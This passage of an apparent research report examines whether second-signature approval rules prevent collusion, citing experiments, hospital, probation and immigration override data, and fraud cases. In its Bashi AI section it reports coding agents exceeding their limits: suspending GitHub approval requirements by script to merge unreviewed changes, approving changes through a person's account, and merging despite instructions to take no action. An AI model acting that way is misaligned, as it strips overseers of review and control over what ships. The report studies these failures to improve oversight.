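The row with a guaranteed €1 is the most relevant to a different-team rule, because a signer from another team, with a fixed salary and no bonus that depends on the release, is in much the same position as the second player. Removing the second player's stake roughly halved the number of reported matches, but pairs still reported more than twice as many as honest players would, so some people will evidently lie to benefit a stranger even when they gain nothing themselves.

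The guaranteed pay may explain part of the fall. In a second experiment, with 236 participants in the United Kingdom, Weisel and Shalvi added £2 to every payoff, including the payoff for reports that didn't match. Pairs with shared profits then seemed to lie somewhat less (p = 0.08), even though a match still added the same amount to their pay. A second player who earns €1 regardless may therefore be more honest partly because an honest report no longer means earning nothing.

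Changing the first player's pay in the same ways had almost the same effect as changing the second player's, even though the second player decides whether the reports match. This suggests that the company could reduce collusion by removing the requester's bonus for shipping on time, which may be easier than finding a signer with no interest in the release.

Some pairs colluded even though the players could not chat, so preventing communication does not always prevent collusion. In the main version, five of the first players reported a six in all 20 rounds, and all five of their partners claimed a match every time. Only five of the second players in the other 15 pairs claimed a match in every round. The second players apparently took an improbable run of sixes as a signal to collude. A requester can send a similar signal by filing an override with an absurd reason and seeing who signs it.

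Two further experiments suggest that sharing responsibility makes wrongdoing easier. In *Partners in Crime* (Behnk, Hao and Reuben, 2017), senders passed information to a receiver and were willing to behave more antisocially when they acted in pairs. In *Easier Together* (2024), Verbel gave participants a choice between honesty and corruption in two games with equivalent outcomes. Participants were more willing to take part in bribery, which needs two people, than in embezzlement, which needs one. Requiring a second signature may similarly let each signer feel only half responsible.

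### Changing the partner

If collusion depends on trust, regularly replacing one of the people involved should make it harder. Abbink (2004) studied staff rotation with a bribery game that Schikora later used as the model for his own. According to *Ethical Free Riding* (Gross, Leib and colleagues, 2018), Abbink found that bribery increases when people keep the same partner, because they come to trust each other.

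Corruption can also build the trust it depends on. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) found that when a leader and a subordinate cheated together, they became closer. Cheating together also affected how much they invested in each other in a later game in which the investor had to rely on the other person's goodwill. Cheating at the leader's expense did not have these benefits. A manager and a direct report who have pushed through one bad override may therefore find the next one easier to arrange.

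Rotation is the closest laboratory test of a different-team rule because both are meant to stop people from relying on an established relationship. But under a different-team rule, a requester can still use the same accomplice in another team for every override, and the two can build trust as teammates would. Rotation would separate that pair, at least for a while.

Rotation and a different-team rule also differ in how they affect the signers' shared interests. In a rotation experiment, the new partner starts as a stranger, as the old one did, and has the same payoffs, so the experiment isolates the effect of familiarity. A different-team rule is also meant to provide a signer with a different manager and a different target. Weisel and Shalvi's changes to the second player's pay are better evidence of how such differences in interests affect collusion. Rotation within one team would probably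 achieve less at the company than in the laboratory, because colleagues who no longer sign for each other still meet every day, while laboratory participants have no further contact with their old partners.

Gross and colleagues tested what happens when people can choose their partners. They recruited 372 participants in Amsterdam for a version of the die-rolling task in which the rolls appeared on a screen, so the researchers could identify every lie. Whenever a pair earned money from a false match, the researchers deducted the amount from a planned donation to charity. Over the three rounds that counted for pay, honest players could expect about €0.88 each on top of a fixed €9, while a fully dishonest pair could earn an extra €9 each. After every three rounds, 160 participants could ask for a new partner and another 160 had to switch. The other 52 kept the same partner throughout.

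When participants could choose their partners, dishonest ones looked for partners who would also lie. Honest participants did not lie themselves, but they stayed with dishonest partners and so profited from their lies, which Gross and colleagues call "ethical free riding". At the company, a dishonest requester would search for a willing signer, and an honest one might keep going back to the colleague who approves everything. Both are possible under a different-team rule that leaves 48 people to choose from, but not if the signer is drawn at random.

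A direct test of the rule would need participants who had first worked in teams with a shared bonus. The experimenters could then let some participants choose a signer from their own team, let others choose one from outside it, and assign the rest an outsider at random. Comparing the three groups would separate the effect of having an outsider sign from the effect of letting participants choose the signer.

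### Reporting a deal

A partner may also hold back for fear that somebody will report the deal. *The behavioural foundations of international anti bribery laws* (2026) describes a bribery game, one version of which includes a monitor who can pay to report an attempted bribe. If the monitor reports it, the person who offered the bribe has only a 50 per cent chance of being fined. The researchers deliberately made reporting costly and uncertain because it often is in real life.

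The monitor resembles an outsider who refuses to sign and tells the security team. A conspirator who confesses in return for amnesty is also trying to escape punishment. The uncertainty would also weaken a different-team rule. In the earlier example, where outsiders report 30 per cent of improper requests, the requester's chance of success would roughly double, from 3 to 6 per cent, if half of the reports led nowhere and the requester could keep asking.

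### From the laboratory to the office

None of these participants risked losing a job. In Weisel and Shalvi's experiment nobody could prove that a particular player had lied, and in Horten's the chance of detection was 0.3 per cent. Schikora replaced the risk of punishment with the fixed cost of 4 units, or 20 cents. Employees who could lose their jobs would probably collude less often than these results suggest. But the participants also had no manager who could punish them for refusing, so in that respect the experiments probably understate how often a subordinate would sign.

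The small stakes could bias the results in either direction. Students may see lying for a few euros as part of the game but refuse to commit real fraud, while someone who would be honest when €6 is at stake may lie for a year's bonus. Weisel and Shalvi found no change in lying when they doubled all the payoffs, but each player still earned only £12 for matching sixes.

Schikora's instructions also avoided mentioning bribery. Participants who did not think of their choices as corrupt may have made them more readily than an official would, although Schikora cites an earlier experiment in which the wording made no significant difference.

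A more serious problem is that the experimenters supplied the partner, so the games leave out the search for an accomplice and the risk of being reported for asking. Low stakes and lenient penalties affect both lone players and pairs, so they may partly cancel out when researchers compare the two, but the difficulty of finding an accomplice affects only pairs. Schikora's finding that two officials were nearly twice as corrupt as one therefore probably exaggerates the harm of adding a signer, and at a company a second signer could well reduce corruption.

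The officials in the bribery games also had nothing to check, because they knew what the deal was and only had to decide whether to take part. The experiments therefore provide no evidence about a signer who catches an honest mistake or notices that someone has stolen a colleague's account. They also did not test overrides of automated decisions. A software block might make collusion harder, because a signer who overrides it cannot claim to have had no warning, or easier, because both signers can say they thought the check was faulty.

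Because the participants were strangers, these experiments probably understate how readily teammates would collude. Anonymous students are a more reasonable comparison for two employees in distant teams who have never met. In Schikora's experiment, such strangers turned most of their initial disagreements into corrupt deals after a second vote or a minute of messages. A rule requiring signers from different teams may therefore lose much of its value if the requester can contact the other signer privately before that signer answers.

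## What approval and override records show

Approval records from real workplaces seldom include what the signers said to each other beforehand, so collusion is hard to observe in them. Researchers who study these records have mostly measured whether the second signer judged independently, and sometimes whether the decision turned out well.

### Merges at a fintech company

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines twelve weeks of software changes at Bashi AI, a London company whose product analyses borrowers' financial documents for credit funds. Manji is the company's technical lead and one of three people on its engineering team. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which covers how a firm protects its customers' data, and wanted to show that a second person had approved every change. It keeps its code on GitHub, where one person proposes a change and, after approval, someone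 merges it into the existing code.

All three engineers used coding agents, AI programs that write code and run commands. The agents had no GitHub accounts and worked through the engineers' accounts. Manji ran many agents at once, and one of them reviewed colleagues' changes and submitted approvals through Manji's account. That account could also merge changes and alter the approval rules.

The company's rule required an approval from an account other than the author's and a passing run of an automated test. Manji checked GitHub's records to see whether each merge had met both requirements beforehand, for the exact version merged. The table covers 723 of the 786 merges and excludes 63 from a bot that updates third-party software components.

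| Period in 2026 | Merges | Approved and tested beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July to 27 September | 391 | 103 (26%) |
| 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 (69%) |
| 3 to 16 October, into the main version | 263 | 263 (100%) |
| 3 to 16 October, elsewhere | 10 | 4 (40%) |

In the first period, administrators could merge without an approval, and most merges had none. In the second, the team worked under the approval rule, but administrators switched it off for individual merges. On 29 September, a script set the required number of approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the setting ten seconds later. From the next day, during security repairs the company had recorded as an emergency, scripts exempted administrators from the rule just before a merge and ended the exemption just after. Altogether, 17 merges that the rule should have covered went ahead without prior approval. Thirteen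 were approved afterwards and four never were.

The "administrators" were mostly software agents. Agents issued every change to the protection settings that appears in the session transcripts Manji saved. An agent could use the same login to approve a change and to suspend the approval requirement. Written instructions did little to restrain the agents. In August, an agent merged two changes even though Manji had told it to do research and take no action.

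From 3 October onwards, the rule worked where it applied, and all 263 merges into the main version had a valid approval. Of these, 192 had one from an engineer's account. The other 71, or 27 per cent, had only an approval that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. In 57 of the 71, the change itself also had marks of an agent's work. GitHub recorded all 71 as ordinary approvals by the technical lead.

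GitHub's record did not show who decided to accept the change. Manji made the decision behind some of the agent's approvals, left others to the agent, and kept no note of which were which. The number that no person reviewed could therefore be anything from none to all 71. The 192 approvals from engineers' accounts are uncertain too, because Manji had no transcripts from their machines. One engineer said that agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews, and that the engineer then checked their findings and decided what to post.

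The record also omits any conditions attached to an approval. The same engineer approved two changes on the condition that someone first fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix.

Manji found no proof of independent review. The team routinely used agents to submit approvals, and nobody had agreed to let through a bad change, so this was not collusion. It was not necessarily careless either, because most of the agent's approvals came from a script that approved a change only if every test had passed on the exact version under review.

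A different-team rule would not have caught the problem, because it compares the account owners' teams. If Manji and the engineers had belonged to separate departments, all 71 merges would have passed. Every agent was also a copy of Anthropic's Claude Code, so the one that wrote a change and the one that approved it may have been prone to miss the same errors. That would mean a high correlation in the earlier formula for overlapping errors.

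Manji proposes giving agents their own identities, counting approvals only from a list of people, and letting only people change the protection settings. The company had not yet tested these measures. Other GitHub users face a similar choice because GitHub's own AI reviewer has been able to submit approvals that count towards the required number since September 2026.

The evidence comes from one small company, and the rule had been fully in force for only two weeks. Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record, managed the two engineers who answered the survey, and wrote the paper with an AI model's help. Client confidentiality prevents outsiders from checking the code or the transcripts, and no auditor has assessed the evidence. The counts of approvals and merges are the most reliable evidence because they come from GitHub's records and don't make Manji look good. The 27 per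 cent figure describes how one team had set up its agents and can't be generalised to other companies.

### Double-checks in hospitals

A hospital study avoided the gap in Manji's records by having observers watch the checks in person. Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before they are given. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in a children's hospital. The observers noted whether the second nurse checked the dose independently or was "primed", meaning that the first nurse had shared information that could influence the result. A reviewer then compared each dose with the patient's medical record to find errors, without knowing how the nurses had checked it.

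Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses.

| What the nurses did when policy required a double-check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

An auditor counting completed checks would have found that the nurses followed the policy 93.5 per cent of the time, even though only one dose in a hundred received two independent judgements.

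Where policy required the second check, Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between double-checking and errors. The odds of an error were 11 per cent lower with a double-check, but the uncertainty ranged from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher. The range is wide partly because the comparison group was small, with only 231 doses given without a full double-check. Almost all of the checks were primed, and the 36 independent ones were too few to show whether independent checks work better.

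Results were better when nurses chose to double-check. Policy did not require a double-check for the remaining 1,577 doses, but nurses did one for 416 of them. The odds of an error were 29 per cent lower for those doses than for the others, and the errors that did occur were potentially less serious. A nurse who asks for help because something looks wrong may get a more attentive check than one who is following a rule. It is also possible that more careful nurses ask for more checks and would have made fewer mistakes anyway, and observation alone can't separate these explanations.

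Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. That is a lot of time for a hospital to spend on a required check if it gets no measurable benefit.

These nurses did what the policy asked but shared information as they worked. They were not colluding, and it would be unfair to call most of them careless. A more recent review of 14 studies, *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), lists interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and having no second nurse available among the reasons that nurses skip checks or don't do them independently. It also describes junior nurses who may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work, and pairs in which each nurse relies on the other to be careful.

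The evidence has not become much stronger since 2020, and according to Zhao and colleagues, there is still too little to show that double-checking leads to fewer medication errors than a check by one nurse. Reminders, training with feedback and barcode systems have improved compliance in some hospitals, but only four of the 14 studies tested such measures, and their results were inconsistent. The reviewers recommend that hospitals define what an independent check is, require it mainly where the risk is higher and provide enough staff to do it.

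The two nurses may also disagree about what the second signature means. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration* compared policies at 16 hospital trusts in England. At one trust, the second signature was meant to confirm that the right patient was receiving the right drug at the correct pump settings, but nurses there thought it confirmed only the contents of the bag or syringe. An approval screen at the example company could cause the same confusion if it didn't specify whether the second signer's approval of a release covered the code, the risk report or only the reason for the request.

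### Supervisors who approve overrides of risk scores

Some public agencies use software to estimate how likely a person is to commit another offence or fail to appear in court, and let officers override the result if their supervisor agrees. One signer therefore manages the other. Agencies can later find out what the person did, so researchers can sometimes measure whether the override predicted it better than the software.

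US federal probation officers use a tool that scores people under supervision on 15 factors, such as criminal history and employment, and sorts them into four risk levels. An officer who disagrees can request a different level, which a supervisor must review and approve. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) covers 259,571 people whose first assessment took place between August 2012 and July 2017. Officers and supervisors overrode the tool in 10.6 per cent of cases, and about 99 per cent of those overrides raised the person's risk level.

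The researchers tested accuracy against rearrests within two years. Their measure was the probability that a randomly chosen person who was rearrested had a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person who was not, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Reason for the override | People | Accuracy of the tool's level | Accuracy after the override |
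|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on sex offences | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policies | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Officer's discretion | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All overrides | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Two people had agreed to each of these changes, and the predictions got worse. The decline was largest for sex offences, where overrides put 93 per cent of people on the highest level, erasing most of the differences the tool had found between them.

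Closer supervision might itself have prevented some arrests, which would make a justified override look like a mistake. Cohen and colleagues reply that the overall rearrest rate was 15 per cent whether they grouped people by their original or their adjusted level. This doesn't rule out an effect of supervision, because both groupings contain the same people and must give the same total. The sex-offence cases provide a better answer. Nearly everyone in that group was placed on the highest level, yet rearrest rates still rose with the tool's original rating, from 6.5 per cent for those rated low to 16.2 per cent for low to moderate and 25 per cent for moderate.

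A second, stronger objection is that the study counted an arrest for a minor offence the same as one for a serious crime. An officer who moves someone to a higher level may be worried about a rare but terrible crime, and the measure would not reflect that concern.

More than half of the reasons officers gave for discretionary overrides, such as drug problems or a criminal record, concerned factors that the tool had already counted. The supervisors approved these overrides, so the second signature did not prevent the double counting. Without knowing how many other requests the supervisors refused, nobody can say how many worse overrides they stopped. In this study, officers and supervisors together made less accurate decisions than the software. The study did not document collusion, and it cannot show how carefully the supervisors read the requests.

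The 10.6 per cent figure is now out of date. The judiciary changed the tool in 2017 to take account of violence. It later told officers to wait for a full background investigation before setting a supervision level for people convicted of sex offences, partly because research had shown that the tool also worked for this group.

### Overrides in immigration detention

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a risk tool since 2012 to recommend whether to detain or release people while their immigration cases proceed. Officers and supervisors can record disagreement with a recommendation, and supervisors can override it. In the tool's first year, staff overrode nearly 22 per cent of its recommendations, according to Vice's *ICE modified its risk assessment software so it automatically recommends detention*. After ICE changed the algorithm in 2014, the rate fell to 7.6 per cent.

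A falling override rate can mean that the software has improved, that staff have come to trust it, or, as at ICE, that the software has been moved closer to the views of the people who are supposed to check it. *The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019) analyses 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, during which the agency used 19 versions of its algorithm, and reports that officials repeatedly edited it to reduce disagreement among officers and supervisors.

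Officers' rate of dissent also rose from about 4 per cent to almost 14 per cent in the run-up to the 2016 election, although the software had not changed. They objected more often to low-risk ratings than to high-risk ones. Koulish and Calvo attribute this to a belief that wrongly releasing a person is worse than wrongly detaining one. If supervisors share that belief, perhaps because they and the officers would both be blamed for a release that went wrong, the second signature adds little protection against unnecessary detention.

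In June 2017, ICE removed "release" from the tool's recommendations, so it could recommend only detention or referral to a supervisor. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, used this sudden change to measure how much the recommendations affected decisions. The share of decisions that ended in release fell from around 10 per cent to around 5 per cent. Before the change, officers overrode advice to release well over half the time but almost never overrode advice to detain. Afterwards, they overrode advice to detain slightly more often, and supervisors responded by overruling more of the officers' decisions to release.

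This is rare evidence of second reviewers refusing, but their refusals moved decisions in the direction that the agency's management had chosen when it changed the software. Hausman suggests that officers followed the advice to detain so closely because they lack a judge's independence. The same could be true of the supervisors, who also answer to ICE's management.

Overrides in favour of release remained rare in the fiscal years 2022 and 2023, and staff often explained them badly. The tool recommended detention for 339,478 people in those years, and ICE released 11,754 of them, or about 3 per cent. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, examined a sample of 266 of those releases. Officers and supervisors had not sufficiently justified 190 of them, or 71 per cent, according to HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG*. The inspector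 general recommended a formal policy on documenting such decisions and has since closed that recommendation.

A thin justification is a sign of carelessness, at least in record-keeping, but the release may have been correct. The sample contained only releases, so it cannot show whether staff gave better explanations when they decided to detain.

Most of the probation overrides made the outcome stricter, whereas the example company's overrides let through something that software had blocked. ICE's releases are the closer comparison. They were uncommon, and supervisors became more willing to stop them, which suggests that a second signer can restrain people who want to loosen a safeguard if the signer's own managers want to keep it. At a company whose managers want the release shipped by Friday, second signers would be under the opposite pressure.

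### Looking for suspicious pairs in a log

An organisation can search its own log for patterns that pre-arranged overrides might leave, although none of these records was built to detect collusion. Three obvious candidates are two people signing together unusually often, a very short gap between the two signatures, and colleagues approving each other's requests. These patterns can neither prove collusion nor rule it out, because honest work produces all three and a colluding pair's record can match an honest one exactly.

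How often a pair must sign together to be unusual depends on how people choose their signers. As an invented example, suppose the company handles 600 overrides a year and has 1,770 possible pairs of signers. If every pair were equally likely, there would be only about a 5 per cent chance that at least one pair would sign together five times or more. But if requesters go to a teammate for 90 per cent of their overrides, and choose evenly among their teammates, eight or nine pairs would reach five by chance. An auditor who assumed that every pair was equally likely would investigate those pairs even though they had done nothing unusual.

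In practice, some pairs sign together more often than others. Sometimes only two people understand a product, or the same two share the night shift. At Bashi AI, a team of three could form only three pairs, so each pair was bound to appear repeatedly among the 263 merges.

Reciprocal approvals are even more common. With the same invented figures, in about 103 of the company's 330 pairs of teammates, each person would have approved at least one of the other's requests by the end of the year without any agreement to do so. Bashi AI's actual records show the same pattern. In the two weeks when the rule was fully in force, the engineers' accounts approved 185 changes from Manji's account, and Manji's account provided the only approval for 71 changes from theirs. The rule required a second account and there were few to choose from, so this happened without anyone trading favours.

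A ban on reciprocal approvals would leave a small team unable to work. A larger company may find it more useful to look for pairs who approve each other's requests far more often than their teammates do, and then check whether their jobs explain the pattern.

The log records only when a signer pressed the button, so a short gap between signatures may be weaker evidence of collusion than it seems. Nobody can read a large change in 20 seconds, but the requester may have gone through the release with the colleague that morning and filed the request once both were satisfied. Such an override is pre-arranged in form but involves no intention to let through anything harmful.

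At Bashi AI, one engineer approved eight related changes within ten minutes and attached a written review of 459 to 870 characters to each. The engineer may have signed without reading, or may have been posting reviews that agents had prepared earlier. The speed of the approvals and the length of the reviews are therefore little evidence of how closely anyone had looked at the changes.

Repeat approvals can also be fast because the signer has already reviewed the same code. In the last three weeks, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals at the company because the proposed change had been altered after someone approved it. In 29 cases, the alteration only brought the proposal up to date with the main version of the code. One engineer described approving an unchanged proposal again as "close to zero effort". A search for fast signatures should therefore leave out repeat approvals of identical code,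 or it will mostly find those.

A long gap before a signature is no more reassuring than a short one, because the signer may have spent six hours studying the request or sitting in meetings.

Even when several signals are combined, most of the overrides they flag may be honest. In the earlier example, one override in 1,000 was pre-arranged, and a fast signature tripled the odds of collusion. Three signals that each tripled the odds would raise the probability to about 2.6 per cent, so more than 97 per cent of the overrides that showed all three would be honest. Even 2.6 per cent is too high, because multiplying the odds assumes that the signals arise independently in honest work. In a small team, the same two people will often sign together, approve each other's requests and do it quickly because they work side by side.

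Refusals could be more revealing. A signer who turns down some requests from most colleagues but never any from one particular friend deserves a closer look. But refusals are rare. In the last three weeks at Bashi AI, reviewers asked for changes to about 5 per cent of the proposals that were eventually merged. If a signer refuses 5 per cent of requests, the chance of 20 approvals in a row for the same colleague is 36 per cent, and it falls below 5 per cent only at 59 in a row. A pair that signs together five times a year would need almost 12 years to reach that number.

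A suspicious pattern is a better reason to examine an override than to accuse anyone. The company should also examine some overrides chosen at random. If it examines only those signed by flagged pairs of signers, it can't learn how many bad overrides come from pairs that look normal, or whether the flags find more bad overrides than random selection would.

Assigning signers at random would make the log easier to interpret, because the company would know how often any two people should sign together by chance. If a pair signed together more often than expected, that would suggest someone was withdrawing and refiling requests, swapping shifts or interfering with the draw. When requesters choose their own signers, the same pattern may only mean that the people involved like working together.

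## Cases in which the second signature failed

Investigators can question witnesses and search offices, so they sometimes learn facts missing from an approval log, such as who knew a colleague's password. In the best-documented failures of joint approval, it is often unclear whether the two signers colluded, and in some cases they did not.

### Punjab National Bank

In early 2018, India's majority state-owned Punjab National Bank reported that staff at its Brady House branch in Mumbai had issued fraudulent guarantees to companies linked to the jeweller Nirav Modi. The guarantees, called letters of undertaking, help importers borrow from banks abroad by committing the issuing bank to repay the loan if the importer does not.

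Several people were supposed to be involved in issuing a letter. *The Government of India v Nirav Deepak Modi* (Goozée, 2022), an English extradition judgment, summarises the procedure from a bank manager's statement. The importer applies with invoices and shipping papers. The branch head approves the letter if the importer has a large enough credit limit or deposits 110 per cent of the value in cash. The foreign exchange department then sends the guarantee over SWIFT, a bank messaging network, records it in the bank's core system and charges a commission.

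India's Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI) accuses Gokulnath Shetty, a deputy manager, and Manoj Kharat, a junior employee, of issuing letters without following this procedure. According to the prosecution case set out in *Order Below Exhibit No. 517*, a ruling of the special court in Mumbai (Gujarathi, 2025), both worked in the foreign exchange department at Brady House.

According to court documents and bank executives cited in Reuters' *PNB fraud* (2018), sending a SWIFT message was a maker-checker process, but Shetty had passwords that let him both enter and approve messages, and in at least some instances a more junior official could do both too. One executive said staff did each other's work when the branch was busy. The Tribune reported that Shetty told investigators he had illegally obtained a high-level password and shared it with Modi's employees and directors. If so, a customer's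 staff could have approved the bank's messages.

These accounts fit at least three versions of events, all of which could look the same in the SWIFT log. Shetty may have entered and approved some messages alone, in which case there was no second signer to collude with. He and Kharat may have agreed to issue the letters together. Or Kharat may have followed orders without knowing what he was doing, as his uncle told Reuters.

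The fraud also depended on keeping the guarantees out of the bank's books. The SWIFT terminal was not connected to the core system, so staff had to copy each guarantee across by hand. Shetty allegedly did not, and the books did not show what the bank owed. An employee of Modi's group said that Shetty also returned the bank's original application papers a few days after receiving them. The unpaid commission might have exposed the fraud. A bank manager calculated that the branch should have charged 2.37 billion rupees on the last 150 guarantees, but it charged only 78 million, or about 3 per cent.

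Investigators counted 1,214 fraudulent letters, issued between 2011 and 2017 and worth about $3.73 billion. The loss was smaller because Modi's companies used money raised with new letters to repay earlier loans. The 150 letters still outstanding dated from February to May 2017 and came to about $1.02 billion before interest. The bank put the total fraud at about $2.2 billion, including similar guarantees for the companies of Modi's uncle, Mehul Choksi, according to Roy's Reuters report, *Top executives at fraud-hit PNB misled RBI, CBI alleges*.

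Shetty worked at the branch from 2010 until he retired on 31 May 2017, although the bank normally rotated its staff. The bank discovered the scheme less than eight months later, after Modi's companies asked for new letters and the bank demanded a cash deposit. Staff then found that eight of Shetty's letters were about to fall due and did not appear in the core system. His departure helped, but the scheme might have continued without him. One employee said that another manager told her in December 2017 that Modi had asked the branch to keep issuing letters without recording them. She was worried because she had been unable to enter six recent letters herself.

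In August 2016, the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, had also warned banks, including this one, about a similar fraud elsewhere. It advised them to consider connecting SWIFT to their core systems and to require a third level of authorisation for large transactions. Prosecutors say that senior executives failed to act on this advice, but Gujarathi discharged one of them, a former executive director, in September 2025. The prosecutor had conceded that the director took no part in issuing the letters.

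Much of the case remains unproved. Goozée decided only that there was enough evidence to convict Modi on one possible view of the facts, which is the test for extradition. Modi's lawyers argued that the bank had knowingly given his companies unsecured credit for years and had turned a commercial dispute into a criminal one. Goozée found this implausible, partly because the letters were missing from the core system, but left Modi's alternative explanations to be decided at an Indian trial. In March 2026, an English court refused to reopen Modi's extradition appeal, according to *Nirav Modi application to reopen extradition appeal refused* (2026), a notice from 3 Raymond Buildings, the chambers of India's barristers.

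It is also unclear what Shetty gained. The ICC reported in 2019 that he denied receiving any money for approving the letters. According to NDTV, the CBI separately charged him and his wife with holding 26.3 million rupees in assets that they could not explain. Even if all of that came from bribes, it would equal only 0.04 per cent of the value of the 150 outstanding letters. An official may therefore approve a huge fraud for a very small share of it, or for some other reason.

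A rule requiring signers from different teams would have rejected Shetty and Kharat, because they worked in the same department. But Shetty could have satisfied the rule alone if he had obtained the password of someone in another department.

An approver from another department in the same branch might also have been too close to be independent. The written procedure already required the branch head's approval, and Modi's lawyers claimed that branch heads had sanctioned the letters. Goozée noted that some of those heads were still under investigation. An approver in a central office would have been further removed. An Ernst & Young partner told Reuters that most private banks in India send SWIFT messages through a central office and connect SWIFT to their own software. The software connection may be more valuable than central approval, because its automatic record would have shown the growing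 debt to anyone monitoring the branch, even if both signers had colluded.

### The Ronin bridge

The attacker who robbed the Ronin bridge in March 2022 obtained five valid signatures without persuading anyone to sign. The bridge moved cryptocurrency between Ethereum and Ronin, a network run by the games company Sky Mavis. Nine computers called validators each held a signing key, and any five could authorise a withdrawal.

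Sky Mavis controlled four of the nine validators. According to Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022), the company's account of the theft, the attacker compromised one employee and used that person's access to reach all four. The fifth signature came from a validator belonging to another organisation, Axie DAO. In November 2021, when the network was overloaded, Axie DAO had allowed Sky Mavis to sign certain transactions on its behalf. They ended the arrangement in December, but nobody revoked the permission, so the attacker could get Axie DAO's signature from inside Sky Mavis's systems.

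The attacker took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar, in two withdrawals. Sky Mavis had no proper system for monitoring large withdrawals. Ronin's *Community Alert* explains that the company discovered the theft six days later, after a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether. The FBI attributed the attack to the Lazarus Group, based in North Korea. This was a case of stolen credentials, not collusion between the organisations that held the keys.

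An invented example shows how much the concentration of keys matters. Suppose an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of breaking into any one organisation, independently of the others, and a break-in gives the attacker control of every key that organisation can use.

| Who can use the nine keys | Chance of obtaining five signatures |
|---|---|
| Nine organisations have one key each | 0.003% |
| One organisation has four keys and five others have one each | 1.1% |
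| The same, but the largest organisation can also sign for one of the others | 5% |

In the last row, breaking into the largest organisation is enough. All three arrangements would appear in a policy document as "five of nine".

A different-team rule would have stopped the theft if it had counted each organisation once, because the attacker needed five signatures and had them from only two organisations. Requiring signatures from at least two organisations would not have been enough, since Axie DAO was a second organisation. But counting each organisation once would also have blocked honest withdrawals whenever two organisations were unavailable, because the nine keys belonged to at most six.

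After the theft, Sky Mavis increased the number of validators to 11 and aimed for 21 within three months and eventually more than 100. The extra keys make theft harder only if other organisations hold them and sign on their own systems. Sky Mavis also said very large withdrawals would need human involvement, which could stop a thief who had collected enough signatures.

### The unauthorised change to Grok

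In May 2025, someone at xAI changed the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, without the required review. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that shapes all the answers Grok gives on the social network X. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes the company's statement that an unauthorised change at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then produced claims about "white genocide" in South Africa.

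Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported xAI's statement that its existing code review process "was circumvented". That wording doesn't establish whether the person who made the change had administrator rights, misused an emergency procedure or had a colleague's help. The account comes from xAI, which had an interest in presenting the change as the act of a rogue employee.

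In February 2025, xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt for biased answers, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). If both explanations are accurate, three months later the company still had not fixed the weakness that allowed such changes.

xAI promised further checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and it began publishing its prompts on GitHub. Publication can help outsiders notice a bad change afterwards, provided that the published prompt is the one in use. It does not prevent the change. In July 2025, the authors of the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) asked the company which of the promised checks it had put in place.

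A rule requiring signers from different teams would not have helped if one person could change the prompt without any approval. The company first needed software that rejected every unapproved change, including changes by administrators. Bashi AI had a similar problem when administrators switched off its approval rule.

The change in the Grok incident affected the chatbot's future answers and did not replace one it had already given, so it was not an override of an AI decision. No documented case has turned up in which two people agreed in advance to override an AI system's decision.

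The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that signers don't collude to override automated decisions. Organisations rarely publish their override logs, and the logs might not show collusion. Even when an investigator uncovers it, the public account may describe it as bribery or payment fraud and not mention that software had blocked the transaction. The claim that such collusion threatens AI oversight therefore rests on theory, on experiments with other tasks and on cases like Punjab National Bank, where the officials were not overriding AI.

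### Collusion in detected frauds

Fraud surveys cover far more cases, but in less detail. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, asks its members about frauds they have investigated in which people abused their jobs for personal gain. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The table uses the 2,054 cases for which the report gives losses by number of perpetrators.

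| Perpetrators | Cases | Share | Median loss | Middle half of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,050 | 51% | $55,000 | $12,000 to $250,000 |
| Two | 373 | 18% | $125,000 | $35,000 to $580,000 |
| Three or more | 631 | 31% | $324,000 | $65,000 to $1.6 million |

Almost half of the frauds involved more than one person, and the median loss was nearly six times greater with three or more perpetrators than with one. But the ranges overlap considerably, as a quarter of lone perpetrators caused losses of at least $250,000, twice the median for pairs.

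Many of the accomplices were vendors or customers, who could not have been second signers. When ACFE asked who else took part, other employees accounted for 48 per cent of the answers, vendors for 29 per cent and customers for 11 per cent. Median losses were highest when customers were involved, at $372,000, compared with $240,000 for vendors and $200,000 for other employees. Two colluding employees need not both have approved anything either, since one might have stolen the goods while the other falsified the stock records.

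ACFE acknowledges that its data does not represent every fraud, so the 49 per cent share with several perpetrators is not the rate of collusion among all frauds. A case enters the survey only if someone detects it and an examiner investigates it and chooses to report it. Groups might be easier to detect, because each additional person can make a mistake or confess, or harder, because the person who should notice the fraud is taking part in it.

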